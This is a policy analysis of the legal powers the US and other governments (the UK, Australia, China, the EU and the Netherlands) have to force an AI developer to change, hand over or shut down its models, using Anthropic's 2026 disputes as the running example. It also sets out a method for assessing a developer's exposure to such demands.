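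Another missing question is who can ship a model update. The assessor needs to know how many people must approve a new version, which countries they work in, and whether the developer can send one customer a different version without other customers noticing. This matters even for a customer that runs the model on its own isolated machines because, as the D.C. Circuit majority observed, the customer will eventually need new versions.

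The location of servers determines which officials can search them with a warrant. An assessor should list separately the servers that hold model weights, those that store customer data and those that answer requests, since a government may be able to reach one kind but not the others. It also helps to know whether the service could move to another country if one site closed, and how long that would take.

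Staff nationality belongs on the list because the June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company's prospectus also warns of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", as Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*. A government could use such actions to pressure a developer without issuing any order about a model. Whether the developer could still run and update its models without its foreign staff matters more than how many it employs. The June order also raises the question of whether the developer can distinguish users by nationality.

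### Choices to make first

Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reproduced in ICANN's *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, recommends setting the scope and time frame of a risk assessment early, because the scope affects what information is available. When assessing vulnerability to compulsion, the scope can also change whether a given finding is favorable.

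The assessor should begin by stating whose interest the assessment protects. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) takes the perspective of a government customer and treats the developer's power to change or withdraw a model as the risk. It concludes that governments need open-weight models that they can modify and run themselves. For a hospital in an allied country that uses the same model, the developer's ability to refuse the US government may be a protection. The government customer and the hospital can agree on how easily the US government could force a change to the model and still disagree completely about the consequences. CFIUS avoids this problem because it always protects American national security. Anyone who borrows its method has to specify whose interest they are protecting, because a report that doesn't will probably mislead someone.

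The period an assessment covers matters because the facts can change. A customer signing a one-month trial can reasonably look at current disputes and officials. A health service that will depend on a model for five years should concentrate on legal powers and physical control. It should also name the events that would reopen the assessment, such as a stock market listing, a new data centre abroad or a new export rule.

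It is best to complete the assessment twice, once for peacetime and once for a crisis, because a single averaged assessment would be accurate for neither. A crisis can change both what governments want and who can stop them, as the Washington judges' reluctance to intervene in wartime showed in April. Woodward and Rogoyski note a similar danger for countries that treat China's open-weight releases as insurance against American pressure. Beijing might change its mind and withhold later versions, for example after someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

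The last choice is how much access to the company the assessor will have. Outsiders can learn much from public documents. For example, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses that a company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the general voting power after the listing, while a separate trust generally elects a majority of the board. This answers much of question 4. Finding out who can copy the weights or approve an update usually takes interviews, internal records and, ideally, a rehearsal. The report should state which of these the assessor had.

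### Laying out the table

The results go into a table with a row for each government and a column for each demand. The home government always gets a row, as does any country that hosts servers or important staff, controls an essential supplier, or has enough customers that losing them would hurt the developer. In the example below, the first row shows what can be learned about Anthropic from the events of 2026, and the other rows list the questions to investigate.

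| Government | Alter | Hand over | Disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (home government) | Company refused looser terms in February; added a stricter filter after the June order | No public case of a demand for weights; unknown | Company switched off two models within hours in June |
| Country that hosts the weights | Could local staff change the model? | Could officials obtain a complete, usable copy? | Could officials close the servers, and would the service move elsewhere? |
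| Country with customers only | Would the developer change the model to keep the market? | What data would it give up to keep the market? | Could officials block the service within their borders? |

Each short entry has a longer note covering threat, vulnerability and consequence. The note also covers how quickly the government could get what it wants and who would notice, which CFIUS's definitions leave out. For the top right-hand entry, the note would record that the US government has the capability and has had the intent at least once. The vulnerability was a centrally run service with no reliable way to sort users by nationality. For an allied business, the consequence was almost three weeks without the two newest models. Everyone noticed the order, which took effect the same evening.

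Past compliance is the best evidence for an entry if the circumstances were similar. The June order, for example, is much better evidence about another export order than about a demand to remove Claude's refusals. Where there is no precedent, the assessor needs to identify a specific legal power or source of leverage and give a plausible account of how the developer would comply. A general impression that a government is powerful shouldn't count, just as it doesn't meet CFIUS's standard of credible evidence.

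A model that reaches customers by several routes may need a separate table for each.

### Recording what outsiders cannot see

Some of the most important evidence is secret. A government may forbid a company to reveal that it has received an order. Private agreements are also hard to examine. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have given the government the right to approve customers for their most advanced systems, but outsiders don't know the terms. The forms that contractors file are usually not public either. Anthropic would have had to complete Standard Form 328 to get its clearance, but the government withholds confidential filings from freedom-of-information requests.

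The absence of any report is stronger evidence that an event did not happen if the event would have been likely to become public. Suppose that 99 in 100 shutdowns would become public, but only one in ten secret handovers of weights. Hearing of no shutdown would then divide the odds that one had happened by a hundred, whereas hearing of no handover would reduce the odds by only a tenth. These numbers are invented, but shutdowns are more likely to become public than secret handovers, which is why the table's entry on handing over weights is "unknown" and not "low".

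An assessor should use different labels for different gaps in the evidence. "None found" means someone looked in places where evidence would probably have appeared. "Not examined" means nobody has looked yet. "Unknown" means the evidence may exist but the assessor couldn't get it. Each unknown should come with the best and worst answers that fit the known facts, a note of who could settle it, and a date. A report like the one about approval rights can go in as "reported, terms unknown", with its source. The form's definition of an "understanding" helps here because it includes oral and implied agreements.

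Anthropic's foreign staff are an example. Rahman found that the company had 219 approved beneficiaries of H-1B visas, which let American employers hire foreign specialists temporarily, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Some may have left, and others may work there on different visas. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) reports that the prospectus doesn't say how many staff could be affected by visa measures. The correct entry is therefore "unknown, probably substantial", with the visa figure as partial evidence. Anthropic could resolve the uncertainty by providing a headcount without names.

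Access to the company fills only some of these gaps. Staff under a secrecy order can't answer truthfully if asked whether they have received one, and in June even Anthropic's leaders did not know the details of the government's concern. Questions about capability work better, because an engineer can usually explain how many people it takes to copy the weights, or demonstrate the process with a harmless file, without revealing whether any government has asked for them.

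## Legal powers of the United States government

Congress has never passed a law on compelling AI developers, so officials rely on powers it created for steel mills, telephone companies and exporters. Under these powers, the easiest order to issue quickly is one to stop a service, and the hardest is probably one to retrain a model.

### New terms and new models under the Defense Production Act

President Biden issued an order under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which covers information-gathering, that made developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The power to compel is in Title I, which Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth was threatening to use against Anthropic in February.

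A priority order under Title I would require a developer short of computing power to answer the Pentagon's requests before anyone else's, though only with the model it already sells. The government routinely places such orders for defence supplies, including software, and its power to do so is well established. A very large order could still crowd out other customers, which would amount to a partial shutdown.

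Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract it would have turned down, if he finds that the company can do the work. Finally, he can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. During the Korean War the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, has found that presidents have barely used it since.

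The regulations let a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. But the Commerce Department can order the company to accept anyway, so these rights protect a developer only while Commerce is unwilling to help the department that placed the order.

If the Pentagon ordered Claude as it is, but without Anthropic's two restrictions, the government would argue that the weights and capabilities are the same and only the terms differ, and that the allocation power expressly covers conditions. Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells, and that since nobody can buy Claude without them, the order is for a product it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is decisive, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. Anthropic's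 sale of Claude Gov on looser terms than its commercial models also helps the government a little, because a restriction that varies between customers looks more like a term of sale than a feature of the product.

Forced retraining is harder to defend, because a model with different weights and behaviour looks like a new product. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe they can make companies accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily make. Baker answers that Congress would have needed to state this clearly, and it didn't. Under its major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court has recently demanded clear authorization from Congress before accepting that the executive has a power of great economic or political importance. The court used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

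The Act's text gives the government some support, since its definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. The government could also argue that custom training is a service Anthropic already performs, because it makes special models for national security customers. A court would probably still be more likely to block forced retraining than new terms, but no court has ruled on either.

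The president has delegated the Title I powers widely. Commerce runs the system for most industrial orders, and the Pentagon can place orders through it. A company has at most about three weeks to accept or reject an order, and much less in some emergencies. The Act doesn't require secrecy, but the contract may be classified. Wilful disobedience carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but the prison term may matter more to its executives.

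A developer that wanted to fight a government order would probably comply under protest and ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days to get. If the government's order concerned terms of use, the Pentagon could use the model freely in the meantime. Baker notes that officials can sometimes get their way just by having the power available.

Title I is also temporary. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress then extended the Act for the duration of a stopgap spending law, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* explains. Trump was still using the Act in October (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* gives the extension's end date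 as 11 December, when the compulsion powers will lapse unless Congress renews the Act again.

A lapse would probably be short. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the last 40 years, one of about ten months and one from October to November 2025. An assessment that covers several years should assume that the powers will be available.

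Congress may narrow the government's powers under the Defense Production Act. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a House bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April, but no senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August. Because the president can declare a national emergency himself, the bill would restrain a determined president less than it might appear to.

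### The All Writs Act and the Apple cases

Prosecutors can also ask a federal court to make a company help them. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". An order must relate to an existing case, such as a search warrant that investigators can't carry out alone. The Act is therefore little use for changing how a model treats everyone, but a prosecutor might use it to make a developer serve one suspect a version of the model altered to draw out evidence.

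The closest precedents come from 2016, when the government wanted Apple's help unlocking iPhones. On 16 February a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, without the phone erasing its data. She signed the order on the day prosecutors applied, before hearing from Apple. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so the court never ruled on Apple's objections.

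In Brooklyn, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein had meanwhile refused a similar request about a drug suspect's phone. This should have been the easier case for the government, because the phone ran older software and Apple could extract the data without writing new software. Orenstein's main reasons were that an order under the Act must agree with the "usages and principles of law", and that Congress had already required telephone carriers to build in the means for wiretapping while exempting companies like Apple. Congress had debated going further but had not done so. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, Orenstein concluded that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

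He also applied a test from a 1977 Supreme Court case, in which a telephone company had to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. Under the test, a court considers how closely the company is connected to the crime, how heavy the burden would be, and whether the government needs the help. Apple had only sold the phone. The order would have made it undermine the security it promised customers, and the government had not shown that it couldn't get into the phone another way.

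Orenstein's ruling would help a developer argue that an order is too burdensome, since retraining a model is far more work than unlocking a phone. It would help less in arguing that the developer is too far removed from the case, because the developer runs the service that the suspect is using at that moment. Other judges also don't have to follow a magistrate judge's decision. Rozenshtein adds that the Defense Production Act would give the government a stronger legal basis than it had against Apple, because Congress wrote that law to compel production, whereas the All Writs Act only fills gaps left by other laws.

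A court can issue an order under the All Writs Act within a day and can seal it. The company can object in the same court and then appeal. If it loses and still refuses, the court can hold it in contempt and fine it until it obeys.

Apple also argued that making it write code was compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts, but neither judge decided the point. Anthropic could argue more plausibly that training Claude expresses the company's values, and that removing Claude's refusals would make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. A court might also see a model that sorts surveillance records for the Pentagon as a tool, since Anthropic would have no audience for anything it expressed. Lin's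 August ruling for Anthropic doesn't settle the question, because it concerned punishment for public criticism.

### Handing over conversations and weights

The government's powers over customers' data are much better established. Investigators can obtain stored conversations with a search warrant if they convince a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. They have used a warrant to get a ChatGPT user's data from OpenAI. Without going to a judge, they can also make a developer preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, so that the records aren't deleted while investigators prepare an application. A judge can forbid the developer to tell the customer. The developer can ask the court to cancel or narrow the warrant, but risks contempt if it refuses to comply. The CLOUD Act extends such demands to data that an American provider stores abroad.

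A national security letter is quicker because the FBI issues it without a judge, usually with a ban on disclosing it. It covers a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records in counter-terrorism and counter-intelligence cases, but not the content of conversations. The recipient can challenge the letter or the ban in court, and faces contempt only if it disobeys a judge's order to comply.

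Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States, including their content, for foreign intelligence. A secret court approves the general rules once a year, but does not approve each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence then send directives to service providers, which must help immediately and in secret. A provider can challenge a directive before the same court. When Yahoo resisted an order under an earlier version of the law in 2008, the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day.

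The statute's definition of a service provider is broad, and Congress widened it in 2024. A company that processes and stores customers' messages probably falls within it, so a foreign user of an American chatbot should assume that the government can obtain their conversations under section 702. Congress set the 2024 version to expire in April 2026, but existing orders can outlast the statute, so an assessor should check the current status of both.

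None of these powers fits a demand for model weights very well. National security letters cover only customer records. Section 702 is for collecting a foreign target's communications, and weights aren't anyone's communications. The law also requires providers to give technical assistance, and the government might try to interpret that requirement broadly, but handing over the company's main asset would be very different from helping to collect a person's messages.

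Investigators could use a warrant to obtain a model's weights if the weights were evidence, for example in an investigation of a stolen model. A grand jury subpoena might also work. Prosecutors don't need probable cause to issue one, though a judge can cancel it if it is unreasonable or oppressive. Either would give investigators a copy to examine for a criminal case, but neither would entitle the Pentagon to run the model for its own purposes.

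A government that wanted a working copy of the model would have a better chance under Title I. It could order the developer to install the model on government hardware. The developer would respond that it supplies a service, not weights, but this would be hard to argue if it already installs models on isolated government machines. The assessor should therefore ask whether the developer has ever delivered a copy to anyone, and on what terms.

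The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The president can't restore that power alone. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no authority for his takeover of the steel mills during the Korean War. The court mentioned two laws that did allow seizures, under conditions Truman had not met. One was the requisition power that has since expired. The other, the Selective Service Act of 1948, still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders for "articles or materials". That phrase probably doesn't cover a file of model weights, and the government would have to pay for what it took.

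### Disabling a service through export controls

Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department most likely based its June order to Anthropic on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally publishes changes to export rules, often after inviting comments. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter to a single company. The bureau has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

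The regulations cover technology as well as goods. If an engineer in a California office shares controlled technology with a French colleague, even in conversation, the deemed-export rule treats it as an export to France. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents. The June order, as Anthropic described it, covered "any foreign national", so it may have gone further than the rule.

Export law fits model weights best, because weights are technology that someone can send abroad. The Biden administration briefly put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, in a rule that the Trump administration abandoned in 2025. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would leave the public service running. It would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, including people the developer might need to fix the problem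 that worried the government.

Officials could instead treat a model's answers as exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which could cover working code for a cyberattack. An answer about French grammar wouldn't count, so to justify cutting foreigners off from the model completely on this ground, Commerce would have to argue that the developer's filters can't reliably stop the dangerous answers.

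The third possibility is that any remote use of a model is an export. This reading would most directly support an order like the one in June, but it has the weakest basis in existing law. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. A bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what older law means, but enacting it would remove most of the doubt.

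In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless finds the government's case persuasive because export controls have long covered intangible technology, and it is more cautious to stop a possible leak before arguing about the technical details. This is a good argument for acting fast when something is clearly an export, but it doesn't settle whether a foreigner's use of a chatbot is one. Loveless also points out that export law has developed thresholds and procedures for chips and encryption over decades, but has barely begun to do so for models that change every week.

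If a developer ignored the letter, Commerce could impose civil penalties or take away its right to export, and wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million each. The developer can apply for a licence or ask the department to reconsider. It has few grounds for going to court, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of whether an agency acted reasonably. It can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, and the uncertainty about remote access would give it a respectable case on the second point.

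These letters can become public. Nvidia disclosed one in a securities filing in 2022, and Anthropic announced its letter the same evening. A smaller restriction, such as a ban on serving a few named customers, could more easily go unnoticed.

Export controls can't recall a model whose weights are already public, because the regulations generally don't apply to published technology and software.

### Emergency economic powers

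The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He can do this in a day, usually by a published order, and the maximum criminal penalties match those for export violations. The act is an obvious tool against a Chinese developer's American business. If used against an American developer, it would work best for cutting off foreign customers, since a purely domestic sale involves no foreign interest.

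The Act doesn't allow the president to restrict the exchange of "informational materials", with some exceptions for information that export law controls. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this limit when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A developer would argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too. It could also cite the tariff ruling, which concerned the same Act. Courts have usually deferred to presidents on whether an emergency exists, so a developer would do better to challenge the measures the president took in response.

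### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for the government to examine new models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places duties on federal agencies. It gave them 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

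Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. The order doesn't require any of this or penalize developers who decline. It also doesn't define "access", so a developer might let officials query the model over a secure connection or might give them a copy. An assessor should find out which, because a copy would already give the government part of what it might later seek by demanding the weights.

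The system has developed quickly. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) described the framework in August as one of the administration's most substantial efforts at formal review. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the framework may build on the testing agreements that major developers already have with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form" and stresses how much machinery it creates.

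The order's section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory licensing or preclearance system for new models. But the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Commerce could therefore impose an export licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later without violating the order. A developer that declines to share a model early breaks no rule, but it has to consider how officials might use their other powers if they learn about a dangerous ability after release.

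### How settled each power is

In the table, "settled" means established practice or court rulings clearly support the use. "Contested" means both sides have serious legal arguments, and "untested" means there is no public example of the government using the power this way on an AI developer.

| Power and use | Who acts, and how fast | Can it be secret? | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order for an existing model | Pentagon or other department; days to weeks | Yes, if the contract is classified | Settled, while Title I is in force |
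| Title I order for looser terms | President or delegate; days to weeks | Yes, if the contract is classified | Contested |
| Title I order to retrain a model | President or delegate; days to order, longer to carry out | Yes, if the contract is classified | Untested; weaker than for new terms |
| All Writs Act order to alter a model | Federal judge; as little as a day | Yes, under seal | Untested; judges disagreed over phones |
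| Warrant for stored conversations | Federal judge; days | Yes, with a court order | Settled |
| National security letter for account records | FBI; immediately | Yes, usually | Untested in public; wording probably fits |
| Section 702 directive for foreigners' conversations | Attorney general and intelligence director; immediately | Yes | Untested in public; wording probably fits |
| Warrant or subpoena for weights | Judge or prosecutor; days to weeks | Partly | Untested; for criminal evidence only |
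| Title I order to deliver weights | President or delegate; days to weeks | Yes, if the contract is classified | Untested |
| "Is informed" letter covering weights | Commerce Department; immediately | Company may disclose it | Untested as a control on weights alone; best legal fit |
| "Is informed" letter covering remote use | Commerce Department; immediately | Company may disclose it | Contested |
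| Emergency economic powers against foreign access | President; a day | Usually public | Untested |

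## Legal powers of other governments

A government can write a law that covers every AI developer in the world, but it can enforce that law only against people, property or income within its reach. Italy's data protection authority faced this limit with two labs. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users even though it had no office in Italy. It restored ChatGPT about four weeks later, with an age check and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training. In January 2025 the authority questioned the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority could do little more than order a block.

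### What gives a foreign government a hold

OpenAI gave way because it wanted European customers. A government's leverage over a developer is easiest to estimate when it comes from revenue. This leverage is limited because a developer will leave a market once obeying costs more than the market is worth.

Local staff can give a government more leverage over a developer than local sales do, because a developer can give up a small market more easily than it can abandon an employee. In September 2021, Russian agents went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and threatened her with prison unless the company removed an opposition voting app. Google removed it, and so did Apple.

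A local subsidiary gives officials a company to fine and a bank account to freeze. A government can still have leverage after the subsidiary closes. The social network X shut its Brazilian office in August 2024 after a judge threatened its representative with arrest. The judge then blocked X across the country, partly because it no longer had a representative, and froze the accounts of Starlink, a satellite business with the same controlling owner. X gave in and was back online in October. An assessor should therefore count what a developer's owners and sister companies have in a country, as well as what the developer has.

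Servers are different because officials can seize them without the developer's help.

A government can have much more leverage over some labs than others. Britain has much more leverage over Google, whose AI division DeepMind has its headquarters in London, than over a lab that only sells its products there.

### The United Kingdom and Apple

The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a telecommunications company a technical capability notice. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group that is challenging the power in court, describes these notices as secret orders that make a company change its services so that the state can use its surveillance powers. A notice makes the company keep or build a means of access, but investigators need separate authority, such as a warrant, to obtain data through it. A notice can require the company to remove encryption that the company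 itself applied, and it can bind a company outside the UK.

Before issuing a notice, the home secretary must consult the company and consider the cost, the technical feasibility and the number of users affected. A senior judge, called a judicial commissioner, must approve the notice. The company can ask for a review, but under a 2024 amendment it must not weaken access during the review. It needs permission to reveal that the notice exists.

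Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting for iCloud, its online storage service. It keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple can't read the files even if it receives a warrant. Apple got a notice in January 2025, as TechSpot reported, and withdrew the setting from British users in February. The law would have prevented Apple from giving the notice as the reason. According to a court filing cited in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice would give access to the data of iCloud customers anywhere in the world.

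Apple took the UK government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the judges refused in April 2025.

By then the American government was also pressing the British government to back down. The tribunal's latest judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) collects the public evidence. In July 2025 a British official told the Financial Times that the dispute was annoying the US vice-president and that the Home Office would have to retreat. On 19 August Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had "agreed to drop its mandate". The Financial Times then reported that the Home Office had issued another order in September. The new order reportedly covers only users in Britain (Channel Insider, *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for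 Access to Encrypted iCloud Data*, 2026). The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal publicly confirmed that the British government had given Apple a notice. The confirmation came 22 months after the first notice. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports the judges' finding that Britain's adversaries would learn nothing from the confirmation that they couldn't learn elsewhere. The tribunal has yet to rule on whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear the case in the first half of 2027.

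Britain seems to have got much of the access it wanted to British users' data, because without the encryption setting Apple holds the keys to most of their files and can comply with a warrant. Its worldwide demand apparently failed, probably more because of the US government than the tribunal. A lab on bad terms with its own government, as Anthropic was for much of 2026, couldn't count on the same help.

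Two members of Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had used the secrecy rule to stop Apple from discussing the details with Congress, although it had let Apple brief the US attorney general, the vice-president and their staff.

The Act defines telecommunications broadly, so it probably covers a chatbot service that stores conversations. If it does, a notice could stop a developer from adopting encryption that would leave the developer unable to read users' conversations. Notices exist to support warrants and similar authorisations, so the home secretary would struggle to use one for other demands, such as removing a model's refusals or obtaining its weights.

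### Australia's bar on systemic weaknesses

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 gives police and intelligence agencies three ways to seek help from companies. A technical assistance request is voluntary. A technical assistance notice requires a company to give help it is already able to give. A technical capability notice, which the attorney-general issues with the communications minister's approval, requires a company to build a new capability. The Act covers anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in Australia, which includes nearly every AI developer. When the Act passed, a company that disobeyed a notice could be fined about A$10 million. An employee who reveals a notice can be imprisoned for up to five years.

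A notice may not require a company to build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection, or prevent it from repairing one. The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects "a whole class of technology". The definition excludes a weakness that the company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person, if this is unlikely to endanger other people's information.

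Critics complain that the Act doesn't explain what a class of technology is, and that a tool for breaking into one phone will often work on every phone of that model. The government can answer that the prohibition expressly rules out new ways of decrypting data and anything that makes encryption less effective for everyone else. That wording gives a company considerable room to argue against demands involving encryption.

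The Act's bar may give an AI developer much less protection. The Act's examples of electronic protection are encryption and authentication, and a model's trained refusal to help with surveillance doesn't look much like either. The bar might therefore not prohibit an order to weaken the refusals for all users, although the agency would still have to show that the change served a purpose such as investigating serious crime. An order to serve one suspect an altered model would be easier to defend because it targets a particular person. Both readings of the Act are untested.

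In the Act's first years police relied mainly on voluntary requests, though companies knew that a compulsory notice could follow.

### China's intelligence, data and AI rules

Western discussions of Chinese labs usually begin with Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017. In translation, it provides that all organisations and citizens "shall support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law". They must also keep secret what they learn about this work, and the state protects those who help.

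American officials have read this as a standing duty to do whatever an intelligence agency asks. Lawyers for the telecoms company Huawei told the US communications regulator in 2018 that Chinese law doesn't let officials make a company plant back doors in its equipment. In support of their view, the phrase "in accordance with law" can be read as a limit, and Article 8 requires the agencies to protect the lawful rights of organisations. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the wording matters little if a company has no realistic way of refusing.

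Clarke's argument is the better one for assessing vulnerability, because it concerns what the government can do. It also makes Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law less important than its fame suggests, because if courts won't restrain the security services, a Chinese lab would be just as exposed without the article.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a company that offers a model to the Chinese public to keep the model's answers in line with "core socialist values". If the company discovers illegal content, it must stop producing it, correct the problem by measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Officials can also inspect the service and ask how the company trained the model. Retraining a model is therefore an ordinary regulatory duty in China, while the US government's legal power to force it is doubtful. The rules don't cover services that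 are unavailable to the public in China, but if a lab sells the same model everywhere, users in other countries will also get the changes made for China.

Under China's Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when the police or state security need data for an investigation. They must not give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official permission.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control catalogue. The catalogue has a prohibited part, for technologies that may not leave China at all, and a restricted part. The draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would restrict models with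 more than 2 trillion parameters, as Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a Chinese business report, explains. How strictly the controls apply to a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreign users. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) and Caixin describe the main cases:

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
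|---|---|
| Website, app or API | Outside the controls |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
| New release of open weights | Automatic licence |
| Chinese company's own computing centre abroad | Simplified licence |
| Deployment on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary export licence |

Beijing is most lenient with online services, where the weights can stay in China and it can still have the developer cut off foreign customers. It is strictest with copies that would be out of its reach. The commerce ministry gives other reasons, including the danger of AI-written malware, but the effect on foreign customers is the same.

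Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the threshold, but the controls do not cover its published weights. A successor of the same size would need a licence. Even if officials grant such licences automatically, the requirement gives them a chance to stop a release, which they may want. AsiaOne cites a July report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

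One part of the proposal took effect immediately. The commerce ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies until the final catalogue is in force. This covers licensing a technology for use abroad and any change that puts its owner or controller outside China, so a lab's sale to a foreign buyer would have to be registered. The ministry can also require registration in other situations by sending a notice, much as the US Commerce Department can with an "is informed" letter. Registration can be quick. DeepSeek and another lab, MiniMax, had completed it by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

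### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission has supervisory powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever those companies are based. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand a model's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights. A developer would argue that officials can test a model without a copy of it, which is true for most tests.

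Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first open a "structured dialogue" and accept binding commitments from the developer instead. Measures under Article 93 are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

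Developers' own duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

The European Commission's powers under the EU AI Act cover demands to alter or disable a model, but they are slower and more visible than the American order of June 2026. The Commission has to give reasons, hear from the company and tie its request to the Act. It also can't use the Act to get a model for spying or war, since the Act excludes AI for military and national security purposes.

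### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

A government can also act against the people who run a company. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods, which no minister had used before. His order let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year. He feared that its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production to China. In early October, at the request of Nexperia's other managers, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put almost all the company's shares under a custodian.

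China responded within days, on 4 October, by barring exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70 per cent of the company's chips. Carmakers began to run short of chips. The Chinese subsidiary told its staff to take instructions from local managers instead of the Dutch headquarters, and the headquarters stopped sending it silicon wafers. The minister suspended his order on 19 November, after China had begun to allow chip exports again, but the court's measures stayed in place.

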